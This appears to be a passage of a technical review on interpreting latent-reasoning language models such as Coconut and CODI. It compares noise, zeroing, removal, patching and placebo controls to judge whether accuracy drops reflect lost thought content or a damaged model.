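The experimenter should average the draws for each question first, then calculate the standard error across questions. Ten draws per question on GSM8K produce 13,190 answers, but answers to the same question are not independent. Treating them as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 3.2, the square root of ten. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, supports paired comparisons and repeated answers to the same question.

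All of this assumes a fresh noise vector for every question. If the experimenter uses one vector for the whole test set, an unusually harmful draw affects every question, and adding questions doesn't average it out. The experimenter then needs to test several vectors and should report how much accuracy varies between them. Claims about a training method also need several separately trained models, because repeating the noise on one model doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

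## When accuracy falls: lost content or a damaged model

Noise can lower accuracy by destroying content the model relied on, or by damaging processing that doesn't use that content, such as attention to the question or the writing of the answer. Accuracy alone usually can't show which happened, except when a model scores well below chance.

### Scores below chance

ProsQA asks a model to choose between two names. If noise erased everything the model had worked out but left its other processing intact, the model could still read the two names in the question and pick one. Guessing on 500 questions would give about 250 correct answers on average, and the calculated chance of getting fewer than 228 is about 2%. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the written-reasoning models got 2 questions right with Llama (0.40%) and none with GPT-2 (0.00%). The modified Coconut model, which they trained to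 remove the shortcut, got 22 right (4.40%).

Random noise contains no information about which name is correct, so it can't make a model choose the wrong name on almost every question. These models must usually have produced something other than either name. Assuming they guessed whenever they named an option, the modified Coconut model named one in about 9% of its answers, and the written-reasoning models in less than 1%. The noise had probably broken the models' ability to produce an answer at all.

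For written reasoning, the likely cause of the drop is that the noise was at or next to the read-out position. That can't explain the Coconut result, because clean tokens separate the last thought from the answer. The modified training may be responsible instead. When the modified model gets fewer thoughts than usual, it writes out the remaining steps, which the original model doesn't do. A corrupted thought might also make it write steps where the scoring program expects an answer. This is speculation, but if it happened, the score would be very low and wouldn't be evidence about what the thoughts contained.

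CoLaR's results look much more like lost content. With GPT-2, its ProsQA accuracy under noise was within sampling error of guessing, and removing its latent steps had much the same effect. The model apparently still gave one of the two names but had lost the information needed to pick the right one.

The experimenter could settle much of this by sorting the outputs into four groups: the right name, the wrong name, some other invented word from the question, and everything else. Roughly equal numbers of right and wrong names would indicate guessing. If the model often gave other invented words from the question, that would suggest it could still write a sentence but had lost track of what the question asked. One of the ProsQA questions that Cui and colleagues print contains 11 invented words, so a model that picked one at random would be right about 9% of the time, which is close to the modified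 Coconut model's score.

The experimenter could also bypass the writing problem by supplying the start of the answer, such as "Eva is a", and comparing the probabilities the model gives the two names. If the right name were more probable only half the time, the model would have no usable information about the answer. If it were more probable 90% of the time, the model would still have that information and would have failed only at writing the answer.

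On GSM8K, guessing scores close to zero, so a model that has lost its intermediate results gets the same score as one that can no longer write a number. Their outputs still differ, since a plausible wrong number suggests lost content and a string of unrelated tokens suggests damage.

### Six ways to disturb a chess model

Ishan Kshirsagar's chess study, *The Weight of Silence*, did record whether the outputs were readable. Kshirsagar fine-tuned Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 12,002 chess positions. Each came with a strong move and a written explanation in five sections, starting with king safety and checks. Coconut-style training then replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts. A third stage, with six thoughts, reduced the share of legal moves to 19%. Kshirsagar had decided in advance to stop if that share fell below 20%, so the study used the four-thought model.

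During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model received a reward of −1 for an illegal move, an unreadable output or a false claim of checkmate. For a legal move, the reward depended on how the move compared with the best one found by Stockfish, a chess engine.

Kshirsagar tested the model before and after reinforcement learning on the same 100 positions, under six conditions:

- **Clean.** The model uses its own thoughts.
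- **Fixed vector.** The average of real thoughts from 30 other positions replaces all four thoughts.
- **Norm-matched noise.** A different random vector, with the same norm as the fixed vector, replaces each thought.
- **Removal.** The sequence contains no thoughts and is four positions shorter.
- **Padding.** Four copies of the padding token, which the model normally ignores, replace the thoughts. The model can attend to them.
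- **Zeros.** A vector of zeros replaces each thought.

A larger run covered only the model after reinforcement learning, on 1,000 positions that included the original 100. The table gives the percentage of legal moves, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of outputs in the larger run that had a readable move.

| Condition | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions | Readable, 1,000 positions |
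|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48 | 58 | 56.7 | 100.0 |
| Fixed vector | 48 | 58 | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| Norm-matched noise | 48 | 60 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Removal | 44 | 57 | 54.7 | 100.0 |
| Padding | 39 | 53 | 46.1 | 83.3 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 | 19.0 |

Legal moves fell from 48% in the clean condition to 1% in the zero condition, but with random vectors of ordinary length the model played as many legal moves as in the clean condition. Someone who ran only the clean and zero conditions might have concluded that the model relied almost completely on its thoughts.

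As the last column shows, only 19.0% of outputs contained a readable move with zeros. About 59% of those moves were legal, compared with 56.7% in the clean run. With padding, about 55% of the readable moves were legal. (The 59% and 55% are calculated from the table.) Nearly all the loss therefore came from outputs without a readable move. The positions that still produced one may have been easier than average, so the similar rates don't prove that the model's chess was unaffected.

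The larger run also gives a better estimate of the small effects. Norm-matched noise turned 33 legal moves illegal and 21 illegal moves legal, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Removal turned 44 legal moves illegal and 24 illegal moves legal (p = 0.021), but this result would not be significant after the correction for five comparisons that Kshirsagar applied to the smaller sample. Before reinforcement learning, noise changed the model's move in 18 of the 100 positions, although its legal-move rate was 48% with and without noise.

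Two features of the model help explain why the content mattered so little. Its thoughts hardly varied between positions, with an average cosine of 0.992 between the thoughts for different boards. That still allows two thoughts to differ by about 13% of their length, so the cosine alone can't rule out useful content. The model also wrote three sections of explanation after the thoughts and before its move, which gave it another chance to analyse the board. (The study does not test this second point.)

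Legality is also a coarse measure. The model matched Stockfish's best move about 10% of the time, roughly as often as a random legal move would, so the study can't show whether the thoughts would help a stronger player find good moves.

Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption. With zeros in place of its thoughts, the model kept 2% of its clean legal-move rate before reinforcement learning and 16% after. The 95% interval for the difference is 5 to 23 percentage points. But the reward penalised unreadable outputs as heavily as illegal moves, so training may have made the output format harder to break without changing how the model used its thoughts. Each version also comes from a single training run.

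### Why another study preferred zeros

Zeros look like a poor choice after the chess results, yet Li and colleagues chose them for their main experiments. They had first compared six ways of overwriting a single latent thought, using a Llama CODI model on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Starting vector | Without noise | With Gaussian noise |
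|---|---|---|
| Zero | Tested | Not tested |
| The original thought | This is the clean run | Tested |
| Average of all thoughts | Tested | Tested |
| Average thought at that step | Tested | Tested |

Li and colleagues measured the flip rate for each step and each method. The methods that changed the thought substantially gave similar patterns across the six steps. Weaker methods generally changed fewer answers but showed the same pattern. They therefore argue that their findings don't depend on the method. They preferred zeros because that method has no noise scale to tune, gives the same result every time and works the same way in every model.

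The two studies compare different things, so these findings contradict the chess study less than they seem to. Li and colleagues checked whether the methods identified the same steps as sensitive, while Kshirsagar compared the total damage each method caused. A method could rank the steps correctly and still exaggerate how much the model relies on all of them.

Zeros would also be less harmful in Li and colleagues' experiment because they overwrote only one thought out of six and let the model recompute any later ones. Most positions therefore still held vectors that the model had produced itself, whereas Kshirsagar overwrote all four thoughts at once. If Li and colleagues zeroed the thought before CODI's small network and normalisation, which they do not specify, the model would probably also have received a vector of ordinary length.

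The architecture of a model like Qwen3 may explain why a true zero input is so disruptive, though this is an inference from the design that neither study tests. Normalisation can't rescale a zero vector, so the first layer's query at that position is also zero. Every key then matches the query equally well, so attention takes a plain average of the values at all the positions it can read. That average becomes almost the entire residual stream at the position, and the next normalisation scales it up to full size. GPT-2 avoids this problem because it adds a learned position vector to every input, so a zeroed thought doesn't enter the model as zero.

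Having no tuning parameter is therefore convenient, but it doesn't guarantee neutrality, because zero is itself a choice of length that some models never encounter.

Zeros may be more harmful than noise in mathematics too. Kshirsagar cites results from Switch, a latent reasoning model built on Qwen3 8B, for problems that it had solved using its latent steps. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% with zeros, 90.5% with norm-matched noise and 81.0% when the model skipped the latent step. These percentages would fit 14, 2 and 4 failures out of 21 problems, or the same proportions of a multiple of 21. Even with only 21 problems, the difference between zeros and the other conditions is large, but the difference between noise and skipping could easily be due to chance.

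However, norm-matched noise sometimes does more harm than thoughts from other problems. The noise wiped out the accuracy of RoT, the model Wei, Jiang and colleagues tested, while thoughts from other problems barely affected it. An experimenter can't know in advance which replacement will leave a particular model's accuracy intact.

### Noise compared with removal

Removing the thoughts provides a baseline by showing what the model can do with the question alone. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) measured this for GPT-2 versions of CODI and Coconut on GSM8K. The table compares their results with the noise results from Cui and colleagues.

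| Model | Clean, removal study | Thoughts removed | Clean, noise study | Noise at σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 43.59% | 8.87% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 34.09% | 3.79% |

CODI scores nearly 17 points lower with noise than with no thoughts, and Coconut nearly 4 points lower. Sampling error is too small to explain either gap, but the checkpoints may differ, because Aswal and colleagues trained their own models while Cui and colleagues used some released ones. The clean scores are close, which makes the comparison reasonable, but models with similar clean scores can differ greatly in how well they answer without thoughts.

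If the two CODI models behave alike, then under noise the model correctly answers at most about a third of the questions it can answer without thoughts. Something in the noisy run must then have prevented the model from using an ability it had.

Accuracy could fall because of general damage or because the model reads a false intermediate result from the corrupted thought. Suppose a CODI model can solve a problem directly but uses the value in its third thought whenever one is present. If the thought were removed, the model would solve the problem directly. If noise were added, the model would use a wrong value and give a wrong answer, even though the model itself was undamaged. The drop would then reflect reliance on the thought. The outputs could also help distinguish the two explanations, because a false intermediate result should usually lead to a well-formed number.

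The gap doesn't appear in every model. The Llama version of CODI scored nearly as well under noise as it did without latent steps, so losing its thoughts would account for most of its drop in accuracy.

Removal is not a perfectly neutral reference either, because it shortens the sequence and puts the two markers side by side, which the model may never have seen in training. Kshirsagar tried to correct for length with padding, but padding did more harm than removal. In 113 of the 1,000 positions, the model played a legal move with removal but not with padding, and the reverse happened in 27. Padding tokens usually fill space that attention ignores, so making them visible gave the model another unfamiliar input.

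### How an unnatural input can mislead

Zhang and Nanda's work on causal tracing showed that moderate noise can disrupt attention as well as remove information. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined the problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, testing three common ways of editing activations without adding random noise. Even these methods pushed the model outside its normal range, producing activations that differed from its natural ones by more than natural activations differ from each other.

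If the next computation multiplies a vector h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call such changes harmless for claims about the computation as a whole. But Gaussian noise spreads over every direction, so part of it almost always changes the result.

They also construct a small network to show how an edit can produce a misleading result. The network has three hidden units and classifies an input as A if any of them switches on. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. The experimenter adds the average difference between A and B to each B input. The network now classifies both B inputs as A, which confirms the experimenter's hypothesis. For one of them, however, the classification changes only because the third unit switches on, which it never does for a natural input.

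Grant and colleagues extend the example by adding a context value to the hidden units. The same edit leaves the network's answer at A when that value is below 0.75 but changes it to a third class, C, when the value is higher. Without the edit, the network answers C only when the value exceeds 1. An edit that looks harmless on one set of inputs can therefore do damage on another.

The same could happen with a noisy thought. It might activate units that no real thought activates, and these might change the answer or ruin the output. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts. In a noise experiment, the corrupted vector is abnormal by design, so it would be more useful to measure the clean tokens that follow it. If their activations stay within the usual range, widespread damage is less likely. (This application to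 noise goes beyond the paper.)

Their example is artificial and shows only that such errors are possible. They also have no general method for telling a harmful deviation from a harmless one, because whether a deviation is harmful depends on the claim the experimenter wants to make.

### Models can recognise noise

Noise may also add information. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, added Gaussian noise to its activations throughout one of them, and asked which sentence had been "perturbed". With enough noise, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. Most models still reached 90% when the sentence had only three tokens, fewer than the latent thoughts in a typical CODI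 model.

The models could also detect noise without a comparison. Fornasiere and colleagues showed them one sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied. When none had been applied, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise level in the test range, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time.

To find the top of that range, they asked an easy comprehension question, such as which of two sentences was about animals, while adding noise to one of the sentences. Every model answered perfectly at low noise levels but began to fail as the noise increased. They took the highest level before accuracy fell below 95% as the point where noise started to damage general ability. The test also ruled out that models favour a noisy sentence whatever the question, because the noisy sentence was the wrong answer about half the time.

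| Model | Highest σ with no sign of detection | Highest σ before comprehension fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Across all eight models, the damage limit was a calculated 1.9 to 4.4 times the detection limit. Each model could therefore detect some noise levels at which it could still answer simple questions. The damage limits varied by a factor of nearly 70 across models, so an experimenter needs to calibrate σ separately for each one.

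In the noise test, corrupting a thought therefore differs from removing it, because the model can detect that something is wrong, and that may affect what it does next. Detection alone didn't spoil the model's answers to the easy questions, but multi-step arithmetic might be more sensitive. The ability doesn't seem to require special training, since an early version of the Olmo model with only basic training located the noise more often than chance.

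These results don't apply directly to Cui and colleagues' test. Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to the output of every attention and feed-forward component at every token of the sentence, so their σ is not comparable with a σ of 100 at one input. Their models are also much larger than GPT-2, and none was trained for latent reasoning. An experimenter could still use the method by running the noise test on questions that a latent reasoning model already answers correctly without thoughts, and treating failures there as a warning of damage.

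### Placebo positions

Another control is to inject the same noise where the answer shouldn't depend on it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used a placebo of this kind for written reasoning. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the answer. They then did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. Their index compares the two falls:

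index = (reasoning fall − placebo fall) / (reasoning fall + placebo fall)

The index is zero if the placebo fall is larger or if both falls are tiny. If replacing the reasoning causes a fall of 2.0 and the placebo causes a fall of 0.1, the index is 0.90, and most of the effect is specific to the reasoning tokens. If the placebo fall is 1.5 instead, the index is only 0.14, even though replacing the reasoning did just as much harm.

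Random positions outside the reasoning can be a poor placebo because they can include the question. Changing a number in an arithmetic problem should change the answer, and subtracting a large fall in accuracy under the placebo would hide reliance on the reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also acknowledge that replacing activations can make a model fragile in ways that the subtraction may not fully correct for.

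ProsQA offers better placebo positions, since most of its statements have nothing to do with the answer. In the example Cui and colleagues print, the question is whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus, and one statement is about someone called Max. An experimenter could let the model finish its thoughts, add noise at σ = 100 to "Max", rerun only that position, leaving the thoughts intact, and then let the model answer. If accuracy still fell to 4%, the presence of an enormous vector in the sequence would be enough to explain the drop.

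A small placebo effect would be less conclusive, because the answer tokens may pay little attention to Max and a great deal to the thoughts. Checking the attention at both positions would help. An extra token beside the thoughts would be a closer match, but the experimenter would have to include it in training so that its presence was not itself unusual. (No cited paper has run this test on a latent reasoning model.)

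### Controls that make a drop informative

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B often became less confident in a correct answer to a physics problem when an irrelevant detail changed. Disabling four attention heads removed almost all of this effect on 20 sets of problems, while random perturbations of the same norm removed about 2% of it. As additional controls, they disabled heads in another layer, inserted activations from other problems, and measured accuracy on 40 more sets to detect damage.

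A noise experiment can't use random perturbations as its control, because they are the intervention. It has to vary the position, the size of the noise, the kind of replacement and the questions instead. The following controls combine the methods above:

| Control | Result that suggests lost content | Result that suggests damage |
|---|---|---|
| Read the outputs | Well-formed answers, with accuracy near chance | Unreadable or irrelevant answers |
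| Compare the probabilities of the two options | The right option wins about half the time | The right option still wins most of the time |
| Put the same noise at an irrelevant position | Little change | A similar drop |
| Use norm-matched noise or another problem's thoughts | A similar drop | Little change |
| Remove the thoughts | A similar drop | A much smaller drop |
| Test questions that the model can answer without thoughts | Little change | A large drop |

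The last two controls can make reliance look like damage if the model reads false results from noisy thoughts when it could have answered without them. Noise at the irrelevant position avoids this problem because it can't replace an intermediate result. Thoughts from another problem may supply a convincing wrong answer, lowering accuracy more than the loss of content alone would.

The most useful additional tests for the modified Coconut model would be norm-matched noise and noise at an irrelevant position. If norm-matched noise lowered its accuracy to about 50%, and noise at σ = 100 on an irrelevant name left it near 93.6%, that would be good evidence that the model had come to rely on the content of its thoughts. If norm-matched noise left accuracy near 93.6%, the 4.40% would measure how badly the model handles an enormous vector, and the shortcut might still be there.

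## When accuracy survives the noise: shortcuts, backup routes and training effects

In the earlier problem about a growing team, a CODI model's third thought decodes to 8, the sum of 3 and 5. Suppose noise destroys that 8 and the model still gives the right answer, 24. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The model never read the 8 from that thought and always worked from the question.
- It normally reads the 8 from the thought, but adds 3 and 5 again when the thought is damaged.
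- It reads the 8 from somewhere else, such as another thought.
- Latent training improved the weights so much that the model can solve the problem without thoughts.

Better weights from training explain where the model's ability came from, not how it uses its intermediate computation, so this explanation can be true alongside any of the others, such as shortcuts or backup routes.

All of this assumes that the noise destroyed the content of the thoughts, but small noise doesn't. Aswal and colleagues added random vectors to the thoughts of GPT-2 models. The length of each vector equaled the distance between the average thought at that step and the average over all steps. Accuracy held on both benchmarks, even though removing the thoughts lowered their Coconut model's accuracy on GSM8K by 28 points. When accuracy survives noise at σ = 100, the result is more informative because almost nothing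 of the original thought remains.

### How much direct answering can explain

The direct-answer baseline is a rough estimate of the accuracy a model could keep with no usable thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained direct-answer versions of GPT-2 and Llama, and Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from latent models. The table compares their results with the noise results from Cui and colleagues, in percent.

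| Model and benchmark | Accuracy under noise | Separate direct-answer model | Latent model, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Coconut, GSM8K | 20.61 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama CODI, GSM8K | 27.45 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Llama Coconut, ProsQA | 99.40 | 87.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama CODI, ProsQA | 99.60 | 87.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-2 Coconut, ProsQA | 89.00 | 76.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 CODI, ProsQA | 80.80 | 76.0 | 80.0 |

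On GSM8K, both Llama models end up below 30.1%, so direct answering could account for all of their remaining accuracy. It may not fully explain Coconut's result, because Coconut scored 20.61% with noise but only 12.1% without thoughts. The three research groups trained their own models or used released ones, so the gap could come from differences between their checkpoints. The noisy run could also have kept something useful, such as the extra positions or results in thoughts that the noise didn't reach.

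On ProsQA, the Llama models score almost 12 points above the direct-answer model even when noise corrupts their thoughts. The corrupted thoughts contain too little information to explain the gap, and ordinary training on questions and answers doesn't explain it either. Latent training must have made these models better at answering from the question alone.

Part of the latent models' improvement over the direct-answer model could come from extra training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Coconut for 50 passes through the data and GPT-2 CODI for 40, but the direct-answer model for only 25. Extra training can't explain the Llama results on ProsQA, where every model had 10 passes. The more likely cause is that the latent models are trained on written solutions, while the direct-answer model is trained only on final answers.

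The models may still have learned a shortcut from those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found one that solves every question in PrOntoQA, the easier logic benchmark. The shortcut is to keep choosing the category with the most onward links until the property in question appears. In one question, for example, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. The facts link vumpus to two further categories and lorpus to only one, so the shortcut starts with vumpus. A model could do this by counting how often each name occurs, without any logic. The paper doesn't test whether the models do this, or whether a similar rule works for ProsQA.

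### How early the answer settles

In their early-stopping experiment, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recorded two points for each question. The first match is the smallest share of the reasoning that gives the same answer as the full reasoning. The stable match is the share after which the answer no longer changes. These are the averages on GSM8K:

| Model | First match | Stable match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written reasoning | 98.1% | 99.3% |
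| GPT-2 Coconut | 54.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-2 CODI | 44.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama, written reasoning | 89.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama Coconut | 19.5% | 22.5% |
| Llama CODI | 30.9% | 37.7% |

Llama Coconut first reached its final answer after an average of only 1.2 of its six thoughts. From the published mean and standard deviation, I calculate that at least 40% of its answers were the same with no thoughts. This fits the noise result, in which the model kept more than half of its accuracy. But the measure also counts wrong answers, so a model that makes the same mistake with and without thoughts appears to have settled early.

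### One model that can answer in three ways

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also used Cywinski and colleagues' design to avoid comparing separately trained models. In this design, one model can answer directly, with written steps or with latent thoughts, and a special token selects the mode. The training loss adds up the errors from all three modes. The table compares two of the modes, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, latent | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, latent |
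|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Coconut | 22.4 | 22.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2 CODI | 27.8 | 33.7 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama Coconut | 29.2 | 30.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Llama CODI | 36.1 | 33.7 | 96.8 | 96.4 |

On ProsQA, latent thoughts don't improve accuracy in any of the four models. Without them, the Llama Coconut model still answers 99.8% correctly, 12 percentage points above the model trained separately to answer directly. This is the clearest evidence that the benefit of latent training on ProsQA comes from changes to the weights.

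The GSM8K results are harder to interpret, because learning to answer directly also changed how well the models did with thoughts. Llama CODI scored 56.0% when trained only for latent reasoning, but 33.7% in the latent mode of the three-mode model. The other three models lost between 6 and 11 points. Training on direct answers may have taught them to make less use of their thoughts, so the small gap between modes can't show how much the original models relied on them. (This is an inference, and it matters less for ProsQA, where latent accuracy changed by less than 4 points.)

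The benefit also varies between experiments. Latent thoughts lowered Llama CODI's GSM8K accuracy by 2.4 points here, but raised it by 4.9 points in the original experiment by Cywinski and colleagues. The model from that experiment gained 15.6 points on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, rising from 67.8% to 83.3%. A model may therefore seem to rely little on its latent thoughts on one benchmark and heavily on another.

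### Patterns that appear without latent reasoning

If accuracy doesn't depend on the thoughts, a defender of latent reasoning might still point to what researchers can decode from them. Aswal and colleagues checked whether these patterns are specific to latent reasoning by training two controls alongside Coconut and CODI:

- A pause-token model, similar to the one Hao and colleagues trained, has learned inputs in place of thoughts, so nothing feeds back from one to the next.
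- A mixed-stage Coconut model keeps the feedback but trains on examples from a different stage 30% of the time.

They also ran the readouts on the untrained base models and on models that write out their reasoning.

Hao and colleagues had argued that Coconut's thoughts explore several branches of the problem and gradually concentrate on the right one, like a breadth-first search. To measure this on ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues stopped the model after a set number of thoughts, supplied the word "Every", and compared the probabilities of the categories it might name next. From zero to four thoughts, the share of GPT-2 Coconut's top choices that led towards the right answer rose from 63.8% to 92.9%. It rose from 65.1% to 97.3% for the pause-token model, which has no feedback between thoughts, so the pattern can arise without that feedback.

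On GSM8K, the logit lens found a correct intermediate result at 62.1% of the pause-token model's thought positions in GPT-2, compared with 41.5% of CODI's. Yet the pause-token model was less accurate than CODI and lost less accuracy when its thoughts were removed. In Llama, the figures were 30.7% for the untrained model and 30.2% for CODI. As the earlier work on probes would suggest, decoding correct intermediate results from a latent model's thoughts is therefore weak evidence that the model uses them.

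### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the thoughts at test time. Each cell gives accuracy with and without them, in percent.

| Model | GPT-2, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA | Llama, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 | 98.0 → 97.8 | 99.6 → 99.6 |
| CODI | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 | 80.0 → 80.0 | 99.8 → 99.8 |
| Pause tokens | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 | 95.4 → 95.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 |
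| Mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 | 96.0 → 91.8 | 99.8 → 99.8 |

The pause-token model shows why removal alone can't measure reliance on a thought's content. The Llama version lost 22.9 points on GSM8K when the pause tokens were removed, although those inputs contained no information about the question. Either the model needed those positions to gather information and compute, or it had never learned to answer without them.

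Removing the thoughts from the GPT-2 version of mixed-stage Coconut unexpectedly raised its accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%. The removal corrected 184 wrong answers and spoiled 74 right ones, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The thoughts seem to have been interfering with the model's answers.

A likely reason is that the model wrote out its reasoning instead, though this is an inference because the paper doesn't discuss the outputs. Ordinary Coconut appears to lose the ability to write solutions by the end of training, but mixed-stage training keeps bringing back the early examples that teach it. An accuracy of 39.1% is far above any that GPT-2 achieved by answering directly in these studies, and close to the 41.9% of the model trained to write its reasoning. If the model did write out its reasoning, removing the thoughts switched it to another kind of reasoning, and the result is little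 evidence of whether it could answer without any.

The same explanation may apply to Llama, whose mixed-stage version may have written out steps even after producing its thoughts. That version scored 51.7% with thoughts, much higher than ordinary Coconut and close to the written-reasoning model's 53.3%, but the logit lens showed correct intermediate results at only 9.0% of its thought positions. Counting the tokens in its answers would show whether it wrote out steps.

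### Restoring the thoughts

Removal shows whether a model can manage without its thoughts. To find out whether they influence the answer when they are present, Aswal and colleagues adapted causal tracing, with another question in place of noise. They ran the model on one question, then on a partner question with a different answer. In a third run, they processed the partner question again but copied in activations from the first question at chosen positions, one layer at a time. They measured how far this moved the output back towards the first answer:

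recovery = 1 − KL(patched run) / KL(partner run)

Both KL divergences are measured from the output on the first question. A recovery of 1 means the copied activations fully restored that output, and 0 means they had no effect. The GSM8K values below are calculated from the average divergences in the paper's appendix.

| Model | All question positions restored | All thoughts restored |
|---|---|---|
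| GPT-2 Coconut | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-2 CODI | 60% | 48% |
| Llama Coconut | 49% | 20% |
| Llama CODI | 55% | 29% |

In GPT-2 Coconut, the thoughts from the first question moved the answer further than the question did. In both Llama models, the question had more influence, which fits with these models keeping a larger share of their accuracy under noise. Aswal and colleagues describe the thoughts as the most effective positions for GPT-2 CODI too, but on average the question had more effect.

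On ProsQA, restoring the question recovered about 90% of GPT-2 Coconut's original output, while restoring the thoughts recovered almost none. This is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use its thoughts than survival under noise is, because a model that uses the question only when its thoughts are damaged could also survive noise. When only the thoughts were restored, they were intact and pointed to the original answer, so such a model should have given that answer, but GPT-2 Coconut's output followed the partner question.

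One weakness is that the partner question usually contains different names. A model might not answer "gerpus" when that word isn't in the question, even if its thoughts indicate that answer. Partner questions with the same two names and the opposite answer would be a fairer test, but no cited paper reports using them. When Aswal and colleagues restored only the outputs of attention, they found small effects at the thought positions on ProsQA, so the influence may not be exactly zero.

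### What the thoughts can do alone

Cywinski and colleagues instead removed details of the question. They took templates such as the team problem, filled each with 50 combinations of numbers, and averaged the activations over them. The averages still carried information about the type of problem but not the specific numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly.

The researchers then put thoughts from the original problem back in. Accuracy rose to about 20%, compared with 55% for the unaltered model. Thoughts averaged across other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but thoughts with different values didn't help. The model can therefore get some answers right by using the intermediate values in the thoughts instead of the numbers in the question.

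In the same model, replacing the last two thoughts with random vectors did not lower accuracy. An experimenter who corrupted only those two might have concluded that the model does not use its thoughts, when it apparently relied on earlier ones.

### Scaling the most sensitive directions

Aswal and colleagues argue that asking whether a model uses its thoughts is too simple, because influence comes in degrees. Their main evidence concerns the directions in a thought that affect the answer most. For each thought, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each coordinate would change the model's error. They collected these gradients over many questions and found the smallest set of directions that accounted for 95% of them. With those directions as the columns of a matrix B, they replaced each thought h with

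h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

BBᵀh is the part of the thought that lies along the sensitive directions. Setting α to 0 deletes this part, values above 1 amplify it, and a value of 1 leaves the thought unchanged. The control experiment applied the same scaling along an equal number of random directions.

On GSM8K, deleting the sensitive part often did great damage, while deleting random directions did little:

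| Model | Clean | Sensitive part deleted | Random part deleted | All thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Coconut | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2 CODI | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2 mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| Llama Coconut | 33.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 12.1% |
| Llama CODI | 44.4% | 11.3% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

GPT-2 mixed-stage Coconut was more accurate without thoughts than with them, but damaging them still cut its accuracy by two thirds, so they clearly affected its answers. Llama CODI also did worse with damaged thoughts than with none. A model that can answer without its thoughts therefore doesn't always do so when they are damaged.

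On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive part left accuracy unchanged or within a point. Amplifying it had a much larger effect, as these flip rates for Coconut show:

| α | GPT-2, sensitive | GPT-2, random | Llama, sensitive | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| 25 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 75.4% | 0.1% |
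| 100 | 34.4% | 1.2% | 79.0% | 0.3% |

The contrast with random directions is even more impressive once the size of the change is taken into account. In GPT-2 Coconut, the sensitive part averages 2.6% of a thought's length, so α = 100 adds a vector about 2.6 times as long as the thought. About 12 random directions out of 768 would capture 12.5% of the length, so the control adds a vector about 12 times as long and still changes far fewer answers. In Llama Coconut, α = 5 changes each thought by only 9% of its length but flips half the answers. (These are calculations from the published ranks and length ratios.)

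The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Amplification never changed Llama CODI's answers on ProsQA. On GSM8K, random directions often did at least as much damage as the sensitive ones. At α = 100, random directions changed 94.4% of GPT-2 CODI's answers, compared with 40.0% for the sensitive directions.

### Why random noise misses these directions

Noise a hundred times as long as a thought leaves Llama Coconut's accuracy at 99.40%, even though a 9% change can flip half of its answers. Normalisation offers a possible explanation, which neither paper proposes. Llama Coconut has two sensitive directions on ProsQA, which normally hold 2.2% of a thought's length. Noise spread evenly over 2,048 directions puts only about 3.1% of its length into any two of them. So once normalisation has removed the excess length, the sensitive part of the first layer's input is about its usual size.

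Setting α to 5 raises the sensitive part to about 11% of the length, a much larger change in what the layer reads. By the same calculation, noise raises GPT-2's sensitive part from 2.6% to 12.5%, roughly the effect of setting α to 5, and this changed none of the answers.

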